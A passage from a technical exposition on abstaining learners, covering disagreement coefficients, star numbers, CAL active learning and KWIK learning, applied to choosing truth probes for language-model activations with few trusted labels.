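The exponent makes the guarantee useless in practice for language models. With 4,096 activation dimensions, d² is almost 17 million. Wiener and colleagues restate the count of edge points for Gaussians whose axes line up with the coordinates, and their sharper bound reduces the exponent from d² to d. Even then, ignoring constants, m would need about 19,000 digits before the guarantee meant anything.

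### More dimensions than labels

An empty bound doesn't prove that coverage is low. For raw linear probes, though, the two tests described earlier showed that the learner always abstains when it has no more labels than dimensions. That result relies on a fact about flat boundaries that takes only a few equations to prove.

Let the activations have d dimensions, and take m labelled questions x₁, …, x_m and a new question x, with m no larger than d. Assume that the m + 1 points are in *general position*, which here means that none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. Write yᵢ = +1 if the label of xᵢ is "true" and yᵢ = −1 if it is "false". Now look for a probe, with direction θ and constant b, that solves

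θ·φ(xᵢ) + b = yᵢ for every labelled question, and
θ·φ(x) + b = s for the new one.

These are m + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, which are b and the d entries of θ. General position makes the equations independent, and there are at most as many equations as unknowns, so they have a solution for any right-hand side. Solving them with s = +1 and then with s = −1 gives two probes. Both fit every trusted label, because a positive score means a probability above 0.5, but they give opposite answers to the new question, so the learner abstains.

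This does not depend on probability or on how the model represents truth. The learner would still abstain even if true statements formed one tight cluster and false statements formed another far away.

General position matters, since the learner in the earlier two-dimensional example could answer at (0, 2) only because that point lies on the line through the two labelled points. But a random draw from a smooth distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on that line. Real activations may lie close to a flat with far fewer dimensions than the full space, but they would have to lie exactly on it for the smaller dimension to be the one that matters. If the points differ at all in the remaining directions, the equations can stay independent and have solutions, though perhaps with enormous entries in θ. An overseer could forbid enormous entries, but that would already narrow the set of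 probes.

Labels beyond the number of dimensions help only slowly. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, called a new point *ambiguous* if one flat boundary that fits the labels puts it on the true side and another puts it on the false side. Those are exactly the points on which the unanimity rule abstains. Cover counted the ways of labelling N points in general position that some flat boundary can produce. The count is C(N, d + 1), where

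C(N, n) = 2 · [the sum of the binomial coefficients "N − 1 choose k" for k from 0 to n − 1],

and a new point is ambiguous under C(N, d) of these labellings. Four points in a plane make a small example. There are 16 ways to label them, straight lines can produce 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, and a fifth point is ambiguous under 2 · (1 + 3) = 8. If all 14 are equally likely, the learner abstains with probability 8/14, or 57%.

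For 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 labels, twice as many, the same ratio is still 98%. When there are many dimensions and more than two labels for each, the ratio is close to 1/(β − 1), where β is the number of labels per dimension. Reducing abstentions to 10% therefore takes 11 labels per dimension, or about 45,000 labels in total. Cover points out that the calculation ignores any bunching of the points by category. True statements presumably do bunch together in a model that represents truth, so the abstention rate with real labels might be lower than calculated once they outnumber the dimensions, though bunching makes no difference before then.

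With 200 trusted labels, a learner that considers every linear probe on 4,096 dimensions answers no questions, while a learner with eight candidates fixed in advance answers at least 96% of questions like the labelled ones. The eight have to be chosen without using those labels, because otherwise the bound must count every probe they could have been chosen from.

The overseers can also narrow the candidates to a set that includes combinations of probes, rather than a short list of single ones. Roger objected to Burns that one must choose among combinations of truth-like directions as well as among single directions. Suppose a label-free search finds five directions, and the overseers allow every linear classifier on the five resulting numbers. That set is infinite, but by Cover's count 200 labels reduce the abstention rate to about 2.5%. With either a short list or this infinite set, the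 overseers discard nearly all possible probes before testing them against any trusted labels, so the zero-error guarantee holds only if they keep the right one.

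## The disagreement coefficient and the star number

When candidates are wrong about the same things, their number, K, overstates how often a learner that requires unanimity will abstain. In 2007 Steve Hanneke introduced the *disagreement coefficient*, a number that accounts for this overlap.

Take the right hypothesis h* and a number r between 0 and 1. The *ball* of radius r around h* is the set of hypotheses that differ from h* on at most a fraction r of all questions:

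B(h*, r) = {h in F : P(h(x) ≠ h*(x)) ≤ r}.

Since h* is always right, these are the hypotheses with an error rate of at most r. The disagreement coefficient, as Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, defines it, is

θ = the supremum, over all r > 0, of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r.

The numerator is the probability that at least two hypotheses in the ball disagree on a random question, and the supremum is the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches as r varies. If θ is 5 and each hypothesis in a set is wrong on at most 1% of questions, at least two of them disagree on at most 5% of questions.

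This turns a bound on error into a bound on abstention. With probability at least 1 − δ, Haussler's bound puts all the survivors of m random labels in a ball of radius (ln K + ln(1/δ))/m, so the learner abstains on at most

θ · (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / m

of the questions. For 1,000 cut-offs θ is at most 2, so 2,000 labels guarantee a coverage of 99% at δ = 0.05, where Theorem 8 guarantees 65%. For any list of 1,000 candidates, this bound is the better of the two if θ is below about 70. For eight candidates it's better only if θ is below 1.7, so a short list gains little from it.

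### Cut-offs, intervals and flat boundaries

Hanneke works out θ for several simple sets of hypotheses. Suppose the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the right hypothesis is a cut-off at z. The cut-offs with error at most r are those within r of z on either side. They disagree on a stretch of length 2r, so θ = 2.

Now suppose each hypothesis marks as true everything between two end points, and the correct end points are a and b. If r is smaller than b − a, each end can move by up to r in both directions, which puts up to 4r of the line in dispute. If r is slightly larger than b − a, the ball also contains very short intervals anywhere on the line. Such an interval can miss everything that is true, which is an error of b − a, and wrongly mark a tiny stretch somewhere else. Together these hypotheses put the whole line in dispute, so θ is the larger of 4 and 1/(b − a). If only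 1% of questions have the answer "true", θ is 100.

For flat boundaries through the centre of a sphere in d dimensions, with questions spread evenly over its surface, θ is between (π/4)√d and π√d. With 4,096 dimensions, θ is between 50 and 201.

Real activations aren't spread evenly over a sphere, but a moderate change in the distribution changes θ only moderately. If the change at most doubles or halves the probability of any set of questions, one of Hanneke's lemmas limits the change in θ to a factor of 4. The lemma doesn't apply to a change from questions people can check to questions they can't, because that change gives a positive probability to questions that had none.

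### At most K − 1 for K candidates

For a finite list, the bound θ ≤ K − 1 follows from the definition. If two hypotheses in the ball disagree on a question, at least one of them differs from h* on it, so the disagreement region consists of the questions that some other hypothesis in the ball gets wrong. There are at most K − 1 such hypotheses, and each is wrong on at most a fraction r of questions. The region therefore has probability at most (K − 1)r, and dividing by r gives K − 1.

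The bound is exact when the errors are equally common and never overlap. Suppose the list contains T and 999 candidates, each wrong on a separate thousandth of all questions. The ball of radius 0.001 contains all of them, and they disagree on 99.9% of questions, so θ is 999. If instead each candidate's errors include all the errors of every better candidate, the disagreement region is the set of errors of the worst candidate in the ball, and θ is 1 however long the list is.

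The running example is in between. Let all nine statements be equally likely.

- Radius 1/9: the ball contains T, N, O and A, which disagree on statements 1, 3 and 5. The ratio is 3.
- Radius 2/9: H joins, and statements 7 and 8 come into dispute. The ratio is 5/2.
- Radius 3/9: all eight candidates are in the ball and disagree on eight statements. The ratio is 8/3.

So θ is 3, well below K − 1 = 7. If only the six checkable statements can come up, T and H never differ, and each of the other six candidates is wrong about exactly one statement. For each statement, the ball of radius 1/6 then contains candidates that disagree about it, so θ is 6.

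Overseers may also want to pool the lists from two searches. Hanneke shows that the disagreement coefficient of the combined list is at most the sum of the two lists' coefficients if both lists contain h*, and at most that sum plus 2 otherwise.

### Asking for a label only when survivors disagree

So far the labelled questions have been a random sample. When unlabelled questions are plentiful and labels are scarce, a learner can look at many questions and ask for the labels of only some, which is known as *active learning*. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a simple rule for this in 1994, now called CAL after their initials:

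1. Take the next unlabelled question.
2. Check whether any two survivors give it different answers.
3. If they do, ask for the label and discard every survivor that the label contradicts.
4. If they don't, go on to the next question without asking.
5. When the budget for labels runs out, return any survivor.

For an infinite set of hypotheses, step 2 uses the two fitting tests described earlier. Under realizability, the labels that CAL skips would not eliminate any surviving hypothesis. Wiener and colleagues point out that CAL therefore has the same version space at every stage as a learner that sees every label. Hanneke describes the rule as, in a sense, the least one could expect of an active learner.

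Every label that CAL requests eliminates at least one hypothesis, since two survivors disagreed and one of them must be wrong. With K candidates it makes at most K − 1 requests, however many questions it goes through. (This count doesn't depend on the questions being random, which is why it matters again in knows-what-it-knows learning.)

Suppose each of the six quirks a person could catch in the running example affects a separate 2% of checkable statements, and all eight candidates are right about the other 88%. Overseers who label randomly chosen statements need an average of 50 · (1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 122.5 labels to eliminate all six flawed candidates. CAL processes the same number of statements on average but requests only six labels. Once only T and H are left, it would request labels only for statements like the one about the program, for which the overseers have no trusted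 label.

Cut-offs on a line show how the saving grows with the number of questions. The t-th question falls in the disagreement region only if, among the first t questions, it is the closest to the correct cut-off on its side. At most two of the t questions can meet this condition, so if the questions come in random order, the probability is at most 2/t. These probabilities add up to an average of at most 14 requests in the first 1,000 questions and 28 in the first million. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of argument to bound the number of abstentions over T questions by 2 log T.

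The general bound has the same form. After t questions the disagreement region has probability of roughly θ/t, times a factor for the size of the hypothesis set, and the sum of 1/t up to m is about ln m. For infinite sets, the *VC dimension* d takes the place of ln K. It is the largest number of questions that the hypotheses can answer in every possible combination. To reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ, CAL needs on the order of

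θ · ln(1/ε) · (d ln θ + ln(ln(1/ε)/δ))

labels, with the logarithms kept at 1 or above. Random labelling typically needs a number that grows like 1/ε. If θ stays constant, going from an error of 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles CAL's cost and multiplies the cost of random labelling by at least a hundred.

### Why requests and abstentions have the same rate

CAL requests a label on exactly the questions where the unanimity rule abstains. If both process the same stream under realizability, the number of label requests equals the number of abstentions, so a theorem about either number also applies to the other.

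Wiener and colleagues proved that several ways of being "easy" are equivalent. Here *polylogarithmic* means growing no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm, and n̂ is again the size of the smallest set of labels that leaves the same survivors. Provided the VC dimension is finite and random labelling needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels, each of these conditions implies the others:

- CAL reaches error ε with a number of labels that is polylogarithmic in 1/ε.
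- The unanimity rule's abstention rate after m labels is at most a polylogarithmic factor times 1/m.
- θ, computed only over radii above r₀, is polylogarithmic in 1/r₀.
- n̂ is polylogarithmic in m.

So if CAL saves labels exponentially for a set of hypotheses, the unanimity rule eventually abstains rarely on that set. For a fixed list of K candidates, the conditions on θ, n̂ and the abstention rate always hold, because K − 1 is a constant. The equivalence is more informative for an infinite set, such as all linear classifiers on the outputs of five probes.

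Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, extended the equivalence to the case where no hypothesis is perfect. Their learner keeps every hypothesis whose error on the labeled examples is within a certain margin of the lowest, and answers when all of these agree. With high probability, its answers match those of the best hypothesis, including its mistakes. They proved that a low abstention rate, a polylogarithmic θ and an exponential saving in active learning are again equivalent. But "low" is a weaker condition here because the bound on abstention includes a term proportional to the best hypothesis's error rate, which extra labels don't remove.

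They also point out that θ can be defined as the largest value over every choice of right hypothesis. This version depends on which questions come up but not on their labels, so it can sometimes be estimated from unlabelled data. Overseers with eight probes could run them on a large collection of texts, treat each probe in turn as the right one, and work out the ratios before using any trusted labels. For the nine equally likely statements, this again gives 3, with either T or H as the centre. The estimate would still assume that later questions resemble the collection.

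### The star number

θ depends on the distribution of questions, and overseers may not know what that distribution will be. The *star number* gives a guarantee that holds for every distribution. In Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, it is the largest number s for which there are questions x₁, …, x_s and hypotheses h₀, h₁, …, h_s such that, among these s questions, each hᵢ differs from h₀ on xᵢ and nowhere else. If there is no largest number, s is infinite.

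In the running example, T serves as h₀ and statements 1 to 6 as the questions. N differs from T only on statement 1, M only on statement 2, and so on through A, U, O and D. These six statements form a star, and no larger star exists among the nine statements, so the star number is 6. A list of K candidates has a star number of at most K − 1, because each question in the star needs its own hypothesis besides h₀. The singletons described earlier reach that limit, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the star number as roughly the number of singletons that can be embedded in a class.

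Stars are the worst case for θ. If each of the s questions in a star has probability 1/s and h₀ is the right hypothesis, then every hᵢ is wrong with probability 1/s. The ball of radius 1/s around h₀ therefore contains every hᵢ, and together they disagree with h₀ on every question. The disputed questions have total probability 1, and dividing that by the radius gives a ratio of s. Hanneke and Yang proved that no distribution makes θ larger, and that almost all the other measures of difficulty in the active learning literature also have s as their worst value.

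The largest possible n̂ is exactly s too. From this, Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, derived an abstention rate of order (s + log(1/δ))/m for any distribution and any right hypothesis. A bound by Hanneke and Kontorovich supplies explicit constants. If s is below m/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner abstains on at most

2 · (s ln 4 + ln((s + 1)(s + 2)/δ)) / (m − 2s)

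of the questions. Cut-offs on a line have a star number of 2. Any three questions include two on the same side of the right cut-off, and a cut-off that is wrong about the farther one is also wrong about the nearer one. With 200 labels and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees a coverage of 92% for any number of cut-offs and any distribution on the line.

For intervals the star number is infinite. Choose any number of points on a line, let h₀ be an interval that contains none of them, and let each hᵢ be an interval short enough to contain only the i-th point. Yet intervals have a VC dimension of only 2, so a learner that always answers can learn them from a modest number of labels. The difficulty comes from the very short intervals. If every interval must cover at least a tenth of the range from 0 to 1, the star number falls to between 20 and 22.

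Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions also have an infinite star number, because a straight line can cut off any single point on a circle, as in the earlier example of the two arcs. Goel and colleagues report that, if the guarantee must hold for every distribution, the number of abstentions over T questions grows more slowly than T only when the star number s is finite, in which case it is at most s log T.

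A learner can have an infinite star number and still rarely abstain in practice. Wiener and colleagues cite Hanneke's result that, for linear classifiers and a distribution with a bounded density on a bounded region, θ stays bounded as long as the correct boundary passes through the region at a point where the density is continuous. Overseers who allow all linear combinations of five probes could therefore have a low abstention rate, but they would need to know something about the distribution to be sure of it. With a fixed list of eight probes, they need only know that later questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

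### Labels that CAL wastes

CAL requests a label for any question in the disagreement region, whether the surviving hypotheses split evenly or only one differs from the rest. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticize this in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* because some of those questions can be much more informative than others.

Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and a pool of 1,033 statements. Ten of the statements split the candidates evenly, each in a different way, so their ten labels are enough to identify the right candidate. Labeling any of the other 1,023 statements rules out only one wrong candidate. CAL takes the pool in random order and uses about 190 labels on average, because most of the disputed statements it encounters eliminate only one candidate.

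Katz-Samuels and colleagues choose the probability of asking about each question to distinguish the remaining hypotheses with as few labels as possible. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, their bounds on the number of labels are never worse than those based on θ. They also construct a pool of n questions on which θ is at least of order √n while their method needs only about log n labels. Any learner that samples evenly from the disagreement region does badly on that pool, so a better analysis of CAL could not fully close the gap. In experiments on four image classification tasks, their method also outperformed existing ones.

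How many labels a learner can save by choosing its questions well depends on which questions are available. Burns's figure of log₂ K bits for choosing among K features implies three labels for eight candidates, but only if each label halves the list. In the running example, the statements about the program and the alloy split the candidates four to four, but the overseers can't label them. Every statement they can label splits the candidates seven to one, so eliminating six candidates takes at least six labels. More generally, Hanneke and Yang proved that for some distributions every active learner needs at least on the order of s or 1/ε labels, whichever is smaller.

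### Decision trees and halfspaces

Two 2026 papers show how much θ can depend on the details of the data. A decision tree classifies a point by testing one feature after another until it reaches an answer. In *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) found that θ is at most of order (ln n)^d for trees of height d in which no path tests the same feature twice, when the data form a regular grid of n points. For a million points and a height of 2, (ln n)² is about 191.

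Both assumptions are necessary. If a path can test a feature more than once, θ is at least of order n^(1/k), where k is the number of features. If the data lie along a diagonal, so that all the features of a point have the same value, θ can be of order n even without repeated tests. A tree can then isolate the point with value 5 by testing whether the first feature is at most 5 and the second at least 5. Since there is such a tree for every point, the whole diagonal is a star. This would be a concern for a decision tree that combined several truth probes, because the scores of probes that all roughly track truth presumably rise and fall together.

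*Halfspaces* are classifiers with a flat boundary, such as linear probes. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, compares a learner that can request a label for any point with one that can request labels only for points in a sampled pool. Only the second is realistic for truth probes, because an arbitrary activation vector may not correspond to any text that a person could judge.

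For boundaries through the origin, only a point's direction matters. Sharma proves that, apart from factors logarithmic in the number of dimensions, learning from a pool takes no more labels than choosing points freely if two conditions hold. The first is that no flat boundary through the origin contains a positive share of the points. The second is that every range of directions, taken together with its mirror image, has some chance of appearing. If either condition fails, a pool learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels for some distributions, compared with ln(1/ε) with free choice. Even when both conditions hold, the pool may have to be enormous, and in three or more dimensions no pool size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution that meets them.

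Sharma also finds how heavy a distribution's tails can be before CAL loses its advantage. The result covers a family of distributions with mean zero and the same variance in every direction, and a parameter sets how heavy their tails may be. At 0 the family includes the Gaussian, and more negative values allow heavier tails. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, θ grows only like ln(1/ε) for every distribution in the family if the parameter is above −1/(d + 1). At −1/d or below, some distributions make θ grow like 1/ε, so CAL has no advantage over random labelling in the worst case. With 4,096 dimensions both thresholds are about −0.00024, so the guarantee allows tails only very slightly heavier than those allowed at 0. With five dimensions they are −1/6 and −1/5, so reducing the activations to a few directions also makes the guarantee much less sensitive to outliers.

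## Knows-what-it-knows learning

Nearly all the bounds on abstention so far assume that questions are drawn at random. The exception is the bound on CAL's label requests. With K candidates, CAL makes at most K − 1 requests, whatever the questions and their order.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) built a framework around guarantees of this kind in *Knows What It Knows* and called it *KWIK learning*, after the title's initials. They had reinforcement learning in mind, where a program learns by acting and its actions determine what it sees next. A delivery robot that avoids a street never finds out how much traffic the street has, so its experience isn't a random sample of the city's streets. Overseers who choose each question after reading the last answer are in a similar position.

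### The protocol

A run of KWIK learning goes as follows.

1. The learner and an adversary both know the set of hypotheses and two numbers, ε and δ.
2. The adversary secretly picks one hypothesis in the set, h*, as the right one.
3. The adversary picks any question x.
4. The learner outputs an answer or ⊥.
5. An answer has to be within ε of h*(x). If it isn't, the learner loses the whole run.
6. After ⊥, the learner sees the label of x. Either way, the run continues from step 3.

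The learner may lose a run with probability at most δ. The number of times it outputs ⊥ must also stay below a bound that does not depend on the run's length. Li and colleagues would like this bound to grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Step 5 prevents the learner from guessing every time, and the bound prevents it from always abstaining. When the answers are true and false and the labels are correct, any wrong answer loses, so ε and δ are not needed.

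The learner gets no label after an answer. In the true-or-false case it doesn't need one, because an answer that is certain to be right already gives the label. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) points out that if the learner did see every label, KWIK would be a special case of a more general problem that penalizes both mistakes and abstentions. In KWIK the penalty is infinite for a mistake and finite for an abstention.

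The *mistake-bound model*, which Nick Littlestone introduced in the 1980s, also has an adversary but doesn't allow abstention. The learner answers every question, sees the label each time, and has to keep its total number of mistakes low.

| Setting | Source of the questions | Labels | What a theorem limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | a fixed distribution | for the first m questions | the share of later questions with a wrong answer or none |
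| Mistake-bound model | an adversary | after every answer | the total number of wrong answers |
| KWIK | an adversary | after every ⊥ | the total number of abstentions, with no wrong answers |

A KWIK learner that abstains at most B times becomes a mistake-bound learner with at most B mistakes if it guesses wherever it would have abstained. The reverse conversion doesn't work, because nothing distinguishes a mistake-bound learner's wrong answers from its right ones when it gives them, even if only three in a million are wrong.

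### A learner that never leaves the second-best path

Li and colleagues motivate the framework with a small navigation problem. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a destination along one of three paths. The agent knows a vector of three numbers for each stretch of path, but not the weights w = [1, 2, 0]. The cost of a stretch is the dot product of its vector with w, and the agent finds out that cost only by travelling the stretch. Every path has four stretches with the vector [1, 1, 1], each costing 3, and the paths differ in their other stretches.

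| Path | Other stretches | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

The agent begins with the middle path because it has the fewest stretches. It observes that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Ordinary regression could fit these observations perfectly with the weights [1, 1, 1], which make the middle path look cheapest. The agent then takes the middle path again and observes the same costs. It can do this forever without discovering that the top path is cheaper, because by following its estimate it avoids the only stretches that would prove the estimate wrong.

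A KWIK learner instead works out which costs follow from its observations. The vector [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so it must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and [0, 0, 0] must cost 0. The bottom path is ruled out because it therefore costs 14. No combination of the observed vectors gives [0, 0, 1], so the learner outputs ⊥ for that cost.

The agent can provisionally treat an unknown cost as zero, which makes the top path look worth trying. It tries the path, observes that [0, 0, 1] does have a cost of zero, and can now work out the cost of any vector. With vectors of length d, such an agent takes a suboptimal path at most d times, because each time it learns the cost of a vector that isn't a linear combination of earlier ones.

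### At most K − 1 abstentions

Li and colleagues' *enumeration algorithm* applies the unanimity rule to a finite set of K hypotheses and receives a label after every ⊥. It abstains at most K − 1 times, just as CAL makes at most K − 1 requests, because each label eliminates at least one remaining hypothesis and never the right one.

With eight probes, the learner abstains at most seven times on any sequence of questions. Asking about statements 1 to 7 in order produces all seven abstentions if the learner gets a correct label after each one, but the overseers can't provide one for statement 7. If the adversary began with statement 7, the correct label would eliminate H, M, U and D, and the learner would abstain only three more times.

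No other learner that is never wrong can guarantee fewer than seven abstentions. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show that K − 1 is the best possible bound if every group of two or more hypotheses has a question on which exactly one member differs from the rest. The adversary can then keep asking such questions and giving the majority's answer, so that each label eliminates only one hypothesis. The running example meets this condition because statements 1 to 6 each single out one of the flawed probes that people can catch, and statement 7 separates T from H.

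K can still be far smaller than the number of possible questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regular customers. One of them, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the list of people present whether there will be a fight. With 20 customers there are 1,048,576 possible lists, and a learner that memorized the outcome for each list could abstain that many times. There are only 20 · 19 = 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm abstains at most 379 times.

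The limit of K − 1 abstentions also holds when none of the hypotheses is right, though the answers may then be wrong. Li and colleagues note that an empty version space would reveal that no hypothesis is right. But with true-or-false answers, the enumeration algorithm's version space never becomes empty, because the algorithm receives labels only for questions that split the surviving hypotheses, and either label matches at least one of them. Eight wrong probes would be reduced to one or more wrong probes, and the learner would stop abstaining with no sign of a problem.

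### A total compared with a rate

If a learner may abstain at a fixed rate, the number of unanswered questions can grow with the number asked. With eight candidates and 50 random labels, under Theorem 8 the learner may abstain on up to 17% of later questions, or about 171,000 in a million. The enumeration algorithm abstains at most seven times, however many questions it is asked. Part of this difference comes from extra labels, since the learner in Theorem 8 gets none after the first 50. But the limit of seven also requires no assumption about where the questions come from, and it cannot fail because of an unlucky draw.

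A limit on the total number of abstentions doesn't restrict when they happen. The adversary could ask 10,000 questions on which all eight probes agree, then seven in a row on which they disagree. The learner would see no labels during the first 10,000, so it would make no progress towards resolving the other seven. The limit is also of little use if it exceeds the number of questions anyone will ask. With 1,000 candidates, overseers who plan to ask 500 questions learn nothing from a limit of 999.

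### Linear functions and linear thresholds

The navigation problem has infinitely many hypotheses, one for each possible vector of weights, yet the learner abstains at most d times. Its method works for any linear function with exact labels. When a question arrives, the learner checks whether the question's vector is a linear combination of the vectors it has stored from earlier questions. If so, the same combination of the stored labels gives the answer. Otherwise, the learner outputs ⊥ and stores the new question with its label. Each stored vector is therefore linearly independent of the earlier ones, and a set of linearly independent vectors in d dimensions can have at most d members.

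Li and colleagues give another example, in which each question is a point in the plane and the right answer is its distance from an unknown point c. One label puts c on a circle, and a label for another question usually narrows it down to two points. The learner can then answer any question on the straight line through the two labelled questions, because every point on that line is equally far from both possibilities. A label for any question off the line determines c, so the learner abstains at most three times.

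The *union algorithm* combines learners for different sets of hypotheses. It runs all of them and abstains if any of them abstains or if their answers differ. In Li and colleagues' example, each question is a number, and the right answer is either its distance to an unknown point on a line or a linear function of it with an unknown slope and intercept. A learner for either set abstains at most twice. The labels for the questions 2 and 8 are 2 and 4, which fit only the distance to a point at 4 or a linear function with slope 1/3. For the question 1, the distance learner therefore outputs 3 and the linear learner outputs 5/3. The combined learner abstains for the third time, receives the label 3 and discards the linear learner. With k learners, the number of abstentions is at most the sum of their individual bounds plus k − 1, because each disagreement eliminates at least one learner.

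These results depend on exact numerical labels. For a linear function, each exact label gives an equation in the weights, and d independent equations determine d weights. When a linear function classifies statements by whether its value is above zero, the label "true" gives only an inequality. The inequality rules out some choices of weights but usually leaves infinitely many others, which differ in every direction.

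Even in one dimension, an adversary can make the learner abstain forever. Suppose that, for the earlier cut-offs on a line, the learner has seen a false label at 3 and a true label at 7. The adversary asks about 5, and the learner abstains. Whichever label comes back, the cut-off still lies somewhere in a gap of length 2, so the adversary can ask about the middle of that gap and keep repeating this. For a finite grid of cut-offs, Sayedi and colleagues' condition gives a worst case of exactly K − 1 abstentions, which grows without limit as the grid gets finer. An adversary can make the learner abstain on all of the first million questions, whereas the learner abstains an average of at most 28 times if the questions come in random order.

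Trusted labels for truth probes are this less informative kind. An overseer can label a statement as true, but can't report what score the right probe would give it. The bound of d therefore doesn't apply to the set of all linear probes, which has no finite bound even in one dimension. In the talk on AI risk that MIRI published, Taylor named realizability and the restriction to very simple sets of hypotheses as problems with KWIK learning. A short list of fixed probes avoids the latter problem, since it has a bound of K − 1 whether or not the probes are linear.

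### What it costs never to guess

On some sets of hypotheses, a learner that may make mistakes can do far better than a KWIK learner. The standard example is the singletons described earlier. In Sayedi and colleagues' version, the questions are all strings of n zeros and ones, and each hypothesis marks exactly one string true. A mistake-bound learner can answer "false" every time until it is wrong. That mistake reveals the true string, so the learner never errs again. A KWIK learner can't answer "false" for a new string while that string could still be the true one, so it may have to abstain on 2^n − 1 strings, which is 1,048,575 for n = 20.

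Conjunctions are an ordinary set of rules with much the same problem as singletons. A conjunction marks a question true if the question has every feature on some list. With n features, a mistake-bound learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes. It answers "false" when unsure, and whenever that is wrong, it learns that the features missing from the question aren't required. Li and colleagues state that a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times.

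The number of abstentions is exponential because some of the conjunctions behave like singletons. If 40 features are arranged in 20 pairs, there are 2^20 conjunctions that require exactly one feature from each pair. For each of these conjunctions, there is a question that has exactly the features it requires and no others. Each conjunction is true for its own question and false for the rest, because every other question lacks a feature it requires. A knows-what-it-knows learner therefore abstains 1,048,575 times in the worst case, while a mistake-bound learner makes at most 41 mistakes.

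Overseers would face this set of rules if they had 40 probes and assumed that a statement is true exactly when every probe in some unknown subset marks it true. The worst case also requires statements that divide the probes in all these ways, and few such statements may exist if the probes mostly agree.

For any finite list of K candidates, a learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most log₂ K mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With 1,000 candidates, that is at most nine mistakes, while a KWIK learner may abstain 999 times. Sayedi and colleagues therefore allow a KWIK learner to make a small number of mistakes.

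### Probes that output probabilities

Thresholding every probe's output at 0.5 discards information that KWIK learning can use. In the form of KWIK learning that Taylor presented, the right answer to a question is a probability y, and the label is "true" with probability y. The learner also outputs a probability, and loses if its output differs from y by more than ε. A question then counts as ambiguous if models that have done well so far disagree about it by more than ε.

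This removes the earlier difficulty with statement 8, where T and H might both give the alloy a 55% chance of lasting. A learner that outputs probabilities answers 0.55 instead of "true", which is correct if the chance really is 55%. More generally, if the outputs of all the surviving hypotheses lie within a range of width 2ε, the midpoint is within ε of each of them, including the correct one.

Labels are much less informative when they depend on chance. Li and colleagues' simplest example is a biased coin whose probability of heads the learner has to estimate. If the label were the probability itself, one abstention would be enough. When each label is a flip, the learner abstains on the first T flips and from then on outputs the share that came up heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, this share is off by more than ε with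 probability at most 2e^(−2Tε²). Setting that equal to δ gives

T = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.05, T is 185 for ε = 0.1 and 18,445 for ε = 0.01. The flips also have to be independent. For the alloy, that would mean using the outcomes of 185 separate samples at sea, since asking the same expert 185 times about one sample wouldn't provide independent labels.

The learner can run a separate copy of this procedure for each kind of question. With ten kinds of alloy, the chance of failure for each must be ten times smaller to keep the total at δ, so each kind would need 300 labels, or 3,000 in total. Li and colleagues point out that efficient reinforcement learning programs already worked this way, treating the probability of each outcome of each action as the bias of a separate coin.

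### Comparing squared errors

The enumeration algorithm can't handle labels that depend on chance. If the right probability of "true" is 0.9, one label in ten is "false" on average, and a learner that discarded T at the first such label would soon lose the right hypothesis. Li and colleagues' *noisy union algorithm* keeps a running score instead.

In the simplest case there are two fixed probes, and one of them always gives exactly the right probability. If their outputs differ by at most 2ε, the learner outputs the midpoint. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, receives the label (1 for true, 0 for false), and adds the squared difference between each probe's output and the label to that probe's score.

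Suppose T outputs 0.9, the correct probability that the label is 1, and H outputs 0.2. If the label is 1, T's score rises by 0.01 and H's by 0.64. If the label is 0, T's score rises by 0.81 and H's by 0.04. On average, T's score rises by 0.09 per question and H's by 0.58. The gap of 0.49 is the square of the difference between their outputs, 0.7, and the same rule applies to any two outputs when one is correct. A label of 0 favors H, but two labels of 1 more than offset it.

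Let S be the sum of the squared differences between the two outputs over all the questions that led to ⊥. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the right probe has the higher score is at most e^(−S/2). The learner can therefore discard the probe with the higher score once S reaches 2 ln(1/δ), which is about 6 for δ = 0.05. With ε = 0.1, each abstention adds at least 0.04 to S, so the learner abstains at most 150 times. If the probes' outputs are 0.99 and 0.01 each time, seven labels are enough.

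Li and colleagues' version is more general because the two components may themselves be KWIK learners that are still learning and only approximately right. It abstains when their outputs differ by more than ε. These disagreements can cause up to 8 ln(3/δ)/ε² abstentions, or 3,276 for the same ε and δ, in addition to those each component needs for its own learning.

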